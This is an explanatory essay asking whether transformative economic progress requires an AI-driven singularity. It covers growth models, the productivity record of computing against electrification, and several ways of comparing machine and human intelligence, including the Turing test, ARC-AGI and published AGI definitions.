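# Whether Transformative Technological Progress Needs a Singularity, and How Machine Intelligence Compares with Human Intelligence

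## What is a singularity, and what counts as transformative progress?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast that the usual ways of forecasting fail. Most people who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it, as machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. Some of them expect the great benefits of computing to arrive during this burst of progress. Others expect the benefits to come gradually, as they did with electricity, which got better and cheaper for decades while firms and households learned to use it. The two groups often misunderstand each other because "singularity" has at least three meanings, and "transformative" progress can mean anything from the internet to an economy that doubles every few years.

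### Origins of the idea

The word "singularity" comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found computing and died in 1957. His friend Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about ever faster technical change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. The one-sentence passage does not mention intelligent machines.

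In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

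Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought von Neumann had still been thinking of normal progress. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge expected one of them to succeed between 2005 and 2030, after which "our models must be discarded". Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Many people would call such a glut transformative progress, so Vinge in effect conceded that transformative progress, in their sense, doesn't need a singularity.

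In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued from trends rather than from a single machine. He claimed that each generation of tools helps to make the next and that success attracts more resources, so the pace of progress doubles about every ten years. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a pace that doubles every decade produces nearly 15,000 years' worth of progress in a century, and Kurzweil expected the doublings to speed up as well.

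The premise is less certain. CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, converts the claim into a growth rate of 7 percent a year. The post calls that rate wildly wrong if progress means gains in human knowledge, understanding or well-being. Kurzweil's best data concern computer speed per dollar, which was doubling every year according to the essay. The benefit people get from computers need not double with it.

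### Three meanings of the word

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature, many of them overlapping. Three matter here:

- A loop of self-improving machines, which is Good's intelligence explosion. AI improves AI, and each generation arrives faster than the last.
- A horizon for forecasting, which is Vinge's sense. Change becomes so rapid, or its makers so much cleverer than people, that nobody can say what comes after.
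- Output that becomes infinite at a finite date. This is a property of certain growth equations, and mathematicians used the word for such points long before futurists did.

Someone can accept one of these and reject the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), made a similar division, with Kurzweil's accelerating change in place of infinite output. He argued that the mild versions of the three ideas support each other while the strong versions conflict. For example, a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to 2099 claims to see past the point where Vinge thought nobody could. The forecaster also assumes that smarter-than-human designers would leave the pace of chip design unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with Good's view.

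People still use the term loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that the singularity had arrived and described it as a stretch of one long exponential with no decisive tipping point, although an exponential has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

### Exponential and faster-than-exponential growth

Whether a quantity runs off to infinity depends on how strongly its present size feeds back into its growth. Let X stand for the level of technology or output, and start it at 1. Suppose first that X grows each year by 2 percent of itself:

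dX/dt = 0.02X

The solution is X = e^(0.02t), which gives about 2.7 after 50 years. The growth rate stays at 2 percent for good. Now suppose that the growth rate rises in proportion to X, so that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast:

dX/dt = 0.02X²

The solution is X = 1/(1 − 0.02t), and at year 50 the denominator reaches zero.

| Year | X when dX/dt = 0.02X | X when dX/dt = 0.02X² | Yearly growth rate in the second case |
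|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 2.2 | 5 | 10% |
| 45 | 2.5 | 10 | 20% |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.7 | infinite | infinite |

For the first 25 years the two curves would be hard to tell apart in noisy data, but their doubling times differ. The first curve doubles about every 35 years. The second takes 25 years to double, then 12.5, then 6.25, and the total time never exceeds 50 years, however many doublings one adds.

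Growth can also beat every exponential without ever reaching infinity. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from the usual equation, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is some measure of AI capability. Growth is exponential when r equals 1, and A goes to infinity at a finite date when r is above 1, so in this family all faster-than-exponential growth leads to a singularity. But if dA/dt = A log A, and A starts above 1, A grows as a double exponential, meaning that its exponent grows exponentially, and it remains finite at every date. In general, there is a singularity if the times needed for all the small steps from A's starting value to infinity add up to a finite total.

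In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek call it a Type I growth explosion when the growth rate rises without limit over time, and a Type II growth explosion when output becomes infinite in finite time. They take the Type I label from Aghion, Jones and Jones, whose chapter on AI and growth discusses singularities as a question for economics.

Sandberg found few if any defenders of the idea that output will actually become infinite, and in Kurzweil's essay growth rates become enormous but stay finite. A singular equation can still describe a real process well for a while, just as an exponential describes the early part of an epidemic. The standard example is the economist Michael Kremer's model of long-run history. In it, more people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and incomes stay at subsistence, so population L obeys dL/dt = cL², the same form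 as the second equation above. World population roughly followed this kind of curve for a very long time, until around the 1970s. The date at which such a model goes to infinity is best read as the latest date by which something outside the model must change the trend.

### Fast change and sudden change

Growth can be very fast and still be continuous, like the hyperbola in the table above. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses "discontinuous" only for a switch to a new mode of growth, which would appear as a sudden jump in what AI can do or in how quickly it improves.

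Most technologies improve continuously, according to the essay, because they consist of many small inventions, and a version lacking some of them usually still works, only less well. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows and gradually improved into muskets and rifles. Powered flight, by contrast, came suddenly because few people were working on it and there is little middle ground between gliding and flying. Nuclear weapons also came suddenly, because a chain reaction does not run until every part is in place. If AI is as valuable as its builders think, neglect will not cause a sudden jump, so anyone who expects one needs a reason to think that intelligence has a threshold as fission does.

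The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed using economic growth to judge the speed of a takeoff (the passage from AI of small influence to AI of overwhelming influence). According to the research group AI Impacts, he counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, which would be unprecedented for the world economy, now growing by around 3 percent. The term "slow takeoff" is ambiguous because the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries.

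Christiano's test also has a weakness. The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI can improve smoothly while it is still too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total output. Suppose AI accounts for 1 percent of world output and quadruples its output every year, while everything else grows by 2 percent. Total output rises by 5 percent in the first year, 13 in the second and 42 in the third, then more than doubles in the fourth. Because output doesn't complete a four-year doubling before it doubles in a single year, the test classifies the takeoff as "fast", even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout. The test measures how much warning economic growth provides, but it is a poor guide to whether the technology advanced suddenly.

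### Three levels of "transformative"

Progress can be transformative on very different scales, and it helps to fix three.

The lowest level is electricity-scale benefits, meaning gains like those of electricity or the internet while economic growth stays near its usual rate. At 2 percent a year, output doubles in 35 years, a large change that feels slow as it happens.

Industrial-revolution-scale change comes next. It means a lasting rise in the growth rate and a change in how most people live and work. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Industrial Revolution raised worldwide growth from near zero to over 2 percent a year.

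The highest level is explosive growth, in which world output grows by about 30 percent or more a year and doubles in under three years. In the 35 years that an economy growing at 2 percent takes to double, one growing at 30 percent grows almost 10,000-fold. The rise from 3 percent to 30 percent would be an acceleration, but steady 30 percent growth after that would be a plain exponential with no mathematical singularity.

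Writers on AI have used "transformative" for all three levels of change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), call AI transformative if it could bring practically irreversible change broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and society, a description that fits electricity. They reserve "radically transformative" for change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016), writing for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), requires that larger scale for the word "transformative" itself. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, one of those two revolutions. A later Coefficient Giving note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative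 AI"*, warns that this is a far larger claim than most talk of "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution". The forecaster Ajeya Cotra set a still higher threshold, quoted in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable, which would raise today's 3 percent growth to the explosive level of 30 percent.

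Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, under which AI could qualify as transformative in any of three ways. It could do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology that then drives the transition. It could do the work that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or for over half of all wages, for about what it would cost to employ people. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition itself.

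Transformative progress does not require a machine with the full range of human abilities. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments. It speeds up research as much as the Scientific Revolution did, but is poor at much else.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, while two related terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, describe abilities. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but *AGI*, a briefing from the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows that definitions vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2023, Google DeepMind set out five levels of performance, from matching an unskilled person to outperforming every skilled one. A few definitions instead name an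 economic result, such as $100 billion in profits or world growth of 10 percent a year, which makes the claim that AGI will transform the economy true by definition. Superintelligence is a higher level of ability than AGI. Bostrom, quoted by Karnofsky, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Reaching one level of ability implies nothing about how soon AI will reach the next.

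### Intelligence explosions and growth explosions

An intelligence explosion happens to AI. A growth explosion, economic growth that keeps accelerating, happens to the economy. Either can occur without the other.

AI could improve itself quickly while the economy responded slowly. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop in software alone from loops that also include chip design and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it needs no new factories. AI systems might therefore go through many generations in existing data centers while people still built power stations and ran clinical trials at about the old speed. The loop might also level off, as most growth processes do. Output would rise in either case, perhaps by a great deal, but its growth need not keep accelerating.

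By contrast, growth accelerates in Kremer's model, which contains people, ideas and food but no intelligent machines. A modern version could include machines that never improve themselves. Sandberg concludes that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once mental capital can be copied, as it would be with AI or software copies of human brains. Machines that do a worker's job and never get smarter can still multiply as fast as factories make hardware. More machines produce more output, which pays for more machines. If some of them do research on batteries or crops, the growth rate can keep climbing.

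### One question for each level

To ask whether transformative progress needs a singularity, then, is to ask about the self-improving loop. No benefit depends on infinite output. A forecasting horizon produces nothing either: an economy that doubled every three years might well defeat forecasters, but their failure would be a result of the growth and not its source. The need for the loop may differ from level to level, which leaves three questions:

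- Can computing deliver gains on the scale of electricity while growth stays near its usual rate and AI does not drive its own improvement?
- Can steady progress, together with diffusion (the spread of a technology into everyday use), raise the growth rate for good, as the industrial revolution did?
- Can world output grow by 30 percent a year without an intelligence explosion, and would an intelligence explosion be enough to get it there?

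## What has steady progress in computing delivered so far?

Computing improved at a fairly steady exponential pace for half a century while people did most of the design work. This makes it the best available test of what progress can deliver without a self-improving loop.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) estimates that desktop computer users have about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, which is a doubling roughly every two years over 50 years. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) quotes Jones making the same comparison with the best computers of the early 1970s. Those machines cost far more than a desktop, so the cost of a calculation must have fallen by an even larger factor.

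Meanwhile, US income per person grew by about 2 percent a year, as it had since the 1870s. At that rate, income rises 2.7-fold in 50 years. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) pointed out that growth stayed on this trend despite the arrival of electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Several of these inventions also automated parts of research, which one might have expected to speed up growth.

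Steady 2 percent growth could mean that computers did little for the economy, or that they helped keep growth from slowing. Jones suggests that new ideas get harder to find, so growth would have slowed without a series of great inventions. To choose between these explanations, economists have to estimate what computers contributed.

### The Solow paradox

In a book review in July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US productivity growth had slowed while computers were spreading. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that output per hour grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2 percent a year from 1979 to 1997.

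One explanation, from Oliner and Sichel (1994), is that computers made up too small a part of the capital stock in the 1980s to have contributed much to growth. In growth accounting, the standard method for dividing growth among its sources, a type of equipment contributes roughly its share of total income multiplied by its growth rate. If computers earn 1 percent of income and their quantity per hour worked grows by 30 percent a year, they add only 0.3 percentage points to growth. According to figures in David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), computers supplied 0.56 percent of the services that American businesses got from their durable equipment in 1979.

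Another explanation is that firms had bought computers without yet learning to organize work around them. The economic historian Paul David made this case by comparing the computer with the electric dynamo.

### The comparison with the dynamo

At the end of the 1890s, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half. David (1990) observed that 1900 was as long after Edison's first power stations as 1990 was after the first microprocessor. Anyone who had judged electricity in 1900 by its effect on productivity would have badly underrated it.

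Much of the delay came from how factories were built. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from long overhead shafts and belts. Many owners who adopted electricity kept this layout and used each motor to turn a shaft that drove a group of machines. This saved some energy, but the factory worked much as before. The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Managers could then place machines in the order that materials passed through them. Factories could be lighter, single-story buildings, and one department could change its equipment without stopping the rest. But it rarely paid to scrap a working factory to get these advantages, so most firms waited until they were building new ones.

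That happened on a large scale in the 1920s, after electricity had become much cheaper. David and Wright studied total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth not explained by more labor or capital, in American manufacturing. They report that it grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

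Electricity was not the only cause of the American surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages rose by 50 to 70 percent relative to other prices, which gave employers a strong reason to use labor better. But Britain, whose economy was in much worse shape, had a similar, smaller acceleration as its factories electrified, which makes it hard to attribute the American surge to local conditions alone.

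Comparing the computer with the dynamo shows why a useful technology can take decades to raise productivity. It doesn't show that productivity must eventually surge, and David and Wright warned against using the dynamo's history to forecast the computer's.

### The surge of 1995 to 2004

A surge had begun by the time they wrote. In *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) estimated how much information technology (IT) contributed to growth in US output per hour outside farming. They counted both the increase in computers, software and communication equipment available to workers and the productivity gains in the industries that made them.

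| Period | Growth in output per hour (% a year) | From using IT (points) | From making IT (points) | Total from IT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 1.56 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.06 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| 2004–2012 | 1.56 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

Growth nearly doubled in 1995, and IT accounts directly for about half of the increase. Almost all the rest came from faster TFP growth in industries that do not make IT. Some of this may have come from reorganizing work around computers, as the dynamo story suggests. Growth accounting cannot show whether it did, because TFP is whatever growth remains after counting the measured inputs.

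Over the whole 38 years, output per hour roughly doubled, and IT accounted for just under half of the growth. So computers contributed a great deal even while growth looked ordinary. But the estimate doesn't exactly measure what the economy would have lost without them, because firms would have spent some of the money on other useful equipment.

The surge lasted nine years, and productivity growth then fell back to its earlier rate. Byrne and colleagues still thought the IT revolution was not over and expected growth of about 1.8 percent a year. *Will history repeat itself?*, a comment on their paper, noted that productivity growth had also slowed partway through electrification before picking up again. Computing had produced no comparable second surge by 2025, when Jones wrote that growth had slowed over the previous couple of decades.

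### Weather, proteins and oil

National statistics provide little information about what the extra computing did. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) looked at particular uses instead in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected records of how much computing power people had applied to chess, Go and three economically important problems, and how good the results were.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation in performance explained by computing |
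|---|---|---|---|
| Weather prediction | Error in temperature forecasts three to seven days ahead | About a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | Match between predicted and real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory offshore wells that find oil or gas | 43 percentage points | 85% |

The evidence is strongest for weather forecasting. Forecasts made three days ahead were wrong by an average of 5.8 degrees in 1972 and 3.0 degrees in 2017. Computing power and forecast accuracy would correlate if both improved over time, even if neither affected the other, but experiments also support the link. Forecasters at the US weather agency can run a model for two hours instead of the usual one to test whether a computer twice as fast would give a better forecast.

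The other two results are weaker. About 200 papers yielded only five protein-folding systems with usable figures for computing power. These included both versions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, which used new methods as well as more computing power. The oil result comes from one company, because the researchers dropped three others for lack of good data. They also removed the long-term trend, because drilling gets harder as the easy wells run out, so the 85 percent applies only to the remaining variation.

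In all these fields, "computing power" also includes the better algorithms that people wrote to use it, so the figures don't show that faster chips alone would have achieved the same gains.

### Why exponential progress bought linear gains

In the table above, each tenfold increase in computing buys about the same improvement. For weather, with C as computing power, the relationship is roughly:

forecast error = constant − 0.33 × log₁₀(C)

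The weather agency's computing power grew by about 50 percent a year, or tenfold in a little under six years. Its logarithm therefore rose by the same amount each year, and the error fell in a nearly straight line. Between 1972 and 2017, computing power went through about eight tenfold increases. At a third of a degree for each, the total improvement comes to 2.7 degrees, close to the recorded 2.8.

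In problems such as weather forecasting and chess, each equal step forward multiplies the computation required. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the length, width and height of each box makes eight times as many. Halving them again takes 64 times the original computation. In chess, if each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million.

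Steady gains in accuracy do not necessarily bring steady gains in benefits. A prediction of a protein's shape may be of little use to a chemist until it is nearly as accurate as an experiment, and then suddenly very useful. But the pattern does show why computing can improve 100-million-fold while other things improve only modestly, since that gain amounts to just eight tenfold steps. It also makes progress fragile because, as Thompson and colleagues point out, the cost of each further step will grow exponentially if computing stops getting cheaper.

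### Why computing stayed a small part of the economy

Computing has spread through workplaces and daily life, but its share of the economy has not kept growing. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tracked the share of US private business income that goes to IT equipment and software as a return on capital. It rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent.

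The share fell because prices dropped faster than quantities rose. For example, if the price of computing halves and firms buy 80 percent more of it, they spend a tenth less on it than before.

The income share matters for growth because growth accounting uses it to weight each year's increase in computing. As computers became abundant, a 10 percent increase in computing power added less to output than it once had. Jones and Tonetti attribute this to weak links, the essential tasks that cheaper computing does not speed up.

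Computers' share of income reflects what people pay for them, which can be far less than what they would be willing to pay. Computers can therefore be useful even if that share is small.

### What GDP misses

Critics of these statistics object that many of computing's benefits are never bought or sold. GDP counts free maps, search engines and weather forecasts mostly through the advertising or taxes that pay for them. Someone who would pay $200 a year for a free service gets a benefit that GDP leaves out.

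Economists can try to measure such benefits by asking people what they would pay for them. Thompson and colleagues cite Lazo, Morss and Demuth (2009), who used a household survey to estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year in the United States. Critics of this method usually object that respondents never have to pay the sums they name, and may have little idea what they would pay for something they have always had free. The estimate also includes the value forecasts had before computers improved them.

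Even large benefits that GDP doesn't count may not explain why growth slowed after 2004. To do so, they would have had to increase by about 1.5 percent of business output every year, reaching roughly 12 percent by 2012. That would take dozens of new free services in eight years, each worth as much as weather forecasting. GDP also missed much of the value of free services that existed before the slowdown, such as broadcast radio and television.

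Some of the missing output is in the IT industry itself. The official price index for microprocessors barely fell in 2012, which made it look as if chips had almost stopped improving. A better index showed prices falling by 36 percent a year from 2006 to 2011. Byrne and colleagues used the better index in their estimates, but they thought official statistics still missed improvements in software and in electronics designed by American firms and made abroad.

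Health may be the most important omission from GDP. GDP includes what a treatment costs but not the value of the years of life it adds, so a cheap drug that saves many lives can add very little to it. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more to people than AI's effect on economic growth. Computing has already helped medicine, for example through scanners, but its contribution to longer lives is much harder to isolate than its contribution to a temperature forecast.

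### The level computing has reached

Computing has delivered benefits on the scale of electricity. It accounted for nearly half the growth in US output per hour over four decades and changed how most people work and communicate, while income per person kept growing at about its usual rate. Change on the scale of the industrial revolution also requires a lasting rise in the growth rate, and the one clear acceleration ended within a decade. If Jones is right that growth would otherwise have slowed, computing contributed more than the steady growth rate suggests, but it still kept growth near 2 percent rather than raising it. Almost all of this evidence predates the spread of general-purpose AI models after 2022.

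## How can a machine's intelligence be compared with a person's?

The general-purpose AI models released since 2022 can do work that earlier computers could not, such as drafting reports and writing software. How much of the economy they can automate depends partly on how their abilities compare with people's. Researchers either compare computer hardware with the brain or compare how machines and people behave when given the same tasks.

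### Brains and computers as hardware

The computer figures below are for the Nvidia H100, an AI chip announced in 2022, and for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. All are approximate.

| Measure | Brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | Up to about 100 meters a second along nerve fibers | About 200 million meters a second in optical cable |
| Switching rate | A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second | A chip runs through more than a billion cycles a second |
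| Operations per second | 10^13 to 10^17 (estimate) | 10^15 for one chip |
| Power | 20 watts | 700 watts for one chip |
| Copying | No known way | Minutes to hours for a trained model |
| Words needed to learn language | 100 million by the early teens | More than 10 trillion for a large model |

A neuron is slow, but the brain has nearly 100 billion of them working at once, so its total computing power could still be large. Carlsmith (2020) tried to estimate it for Open Philanthropy, after consulting more than 30 experts. He measured it in FLOP/s, the number of simple calculations a computer does each second. His best-known estimate counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between neurons, and asks how many calculations a computer would need to reproduce the effect of each:

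(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 signals a second) × (1 to 100 calculations per signal) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

He argued that the brain's other processes, such as slower chemical signals, would not add much. If single neurons do far more complicated things than the estimate assumes, it is too low.

Carlsmith used three other methods. One takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina, and scales up the computing power they need for it to the whole brain. Another starts from physics, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. On 20 watts, the brain could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, which suggests a rough ceiling on its computing. The last compares how much information moves around inside brains and computers. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software.

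By that estimate, a single H100 has about as much computing power as a brain, and the brain is about 35 times as energy-efficient. But the range is so wide that either could be more efficient. At 10^13 FLOP/s the chip would be more efficient, while at 10^17 the brain would be 3,500 times as efficient. The difference also matters less for automation than it may seem, because at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour the chip uses 14 cents' worth of electricity an hour, far less than anyone's wage in a rich country.

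A more important difference is that a company can train a model once and run as many copies as it has chips for, whereas each person takes about two decades to raise and educate.

People seem to be far ahead in learning from little data. A large model trains on roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child encounters by the early teens. That ratio somewhat overstates the gap, because the model also learns dozens of languages, programming and a good deal of law and medicine from those words. A child also learns from sight, sound and touch, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Even so, no one has trained a model to a child's general competence using only the experience a child gets.

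A machine with as much computing power as a brain won't necessarily match a person's abilities, because ability also depends on software. In 2008 the American supercomputer Roadrunner became the first machine to sustain 10^15 FLOP/s, but nobody had a program that would let it hold a conversation, either then or when its owners switched it off in 2013. A pocket calculator has a tiny fraction of a brain's computing power, yet it does long division better than any person. Estimates like Carlsmith's help to show when hardware stops being the main obstacle, but researchers have to test a machine to learn what it can do.

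### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes of questioning.

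Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a Turing test for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), which METR cites as evidence that people have trouble telling AI text from human text. Each interrogator talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to play a shy young person who used internet slang, and 36 percent of the time without that character. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

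Whether GPT-4.5 passed therefore depends on the pass mark. By Turing's prediction, the machine must fool interrogators at least 30 percent of the time, which GPT-4.5 did with or without the character. If passing means being as convincing as a real person, the mark is 50 percent, which GPT-4.5 reached only with the character.

ELIZA came within seven percentage points of Turing's mark, although it understands nothing and mostly turns people's statements into questions. A five-minute chat with an untrained interrogator is evidently not a demanding test of intelligence. The test also penalizes superhuman skill, since an interrogator would recognize a machine that multiplied ten-digit numbers instantly.

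### Legg and Hutter's formula

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that did not refer to people at all. In 2007 they defined the intelligence of an agent, meaning anything that acts to earn rewards, as its average success across all possible environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score.
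- π is the agent, described by how it chooses its next action.
- μ is one environment, such as a maze or a card game, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce, with total reward limited to 1 in each.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so it measures how complex the environment is.

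The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit in the program an environment needs. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. An agent scores well if it finds simple patterns wherever they occur, so a specialist in one game scores badly.

The formula is a definition, not a practical test. No program can compute K for every environment, and the value of K depends on the programming language used. Nobody knows what a person would score, but people might do poorly because most short programs produce environments unlike anything in ordinary life.

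Other researchers have tried to make the idea usable. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which surveys tests, lists one by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe that generates interactive environments automatically and adjusts to each agent's speed and ability. The survey concludes that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

### Chollet's efficiency in learning skills

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled by giving it enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By this standard, a program that needs millions of games to master chess is less intelligent than a child who learns the rules in an afternoon, even if the program plays far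 better.

Chollet turned the idea into a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI. In the early versions, the test taker saw a few pairs of colored grids and had to find the rule that turned the first grid in each pair into the second. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity.

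Players score higher by using fewer actions. If people typically need 10 actions to finish a level and a model needs 20, its efficiency is one half. The score is the square of that, so the model gets 25 percent. A model that needs 100 actions gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more because a player can pass the early ones by luck.

This captures only part of Chollet's idea. The score counts moves but not the thinking between them, so a model could spend hours on each move without losing points. It also ignores earlier practice, which can make a model look like a more efficient learner than it is. The foundation found signs of such practice with an earlier version of the puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC numbering for the colors even though its instructions didn't mention ARC or the numbering, so its training data probably included a lot of ARC material.

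### Morris and colleagues' grid

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can handle. The rows of its grid are five levels of performance, and the columns are narrow and general systems.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
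| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as the top 10 percent of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1 percent of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, is superhuman and narrow. METR reports that the grid classes systems like ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that they rank as Competent and narrow. Both can be right, because a model may write short essays as well as the median skilled adult and still fall below that level on most other tasks.

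The grid makes vague claims more precise, but it doesn't specify which tasks count or how many of them a general system must master. The comparison group also changes with the task. Because most adults can write a letter but few can read a brain scan, the median performer is an ordinary person on the first task and a trained specialist on the second. A "Competent" general system would need to match a different group of people on nearly every task.

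### Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, the paper takes its list of tasks from psychology, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. Each group points to a broad ability, such as reasoning or memory.

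Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of these abilities for machines and made each worth 10 percent of a system's total score.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to understanding long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
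| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning, inferring others' beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning from recent experience and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
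| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting and comparing quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is scored in parts. In memory retrieval, for example, a model can earn six points for producing ideas and words quickly and four for not making things up. Both models earned four points for producing ideas and words quickly and none for not making things up. Speed has ten parts worth one point each, and both models earned points only for reading, writing and arithmetic.

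A system gets no credit for exceeding the human standard. GPT-5 reads far faster than any person, but reading speed is worth one point at most. The total therefore measures how much of a well-educated person's range of abilities a model covers. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 percent represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, so many university graduates would presumably score lower.

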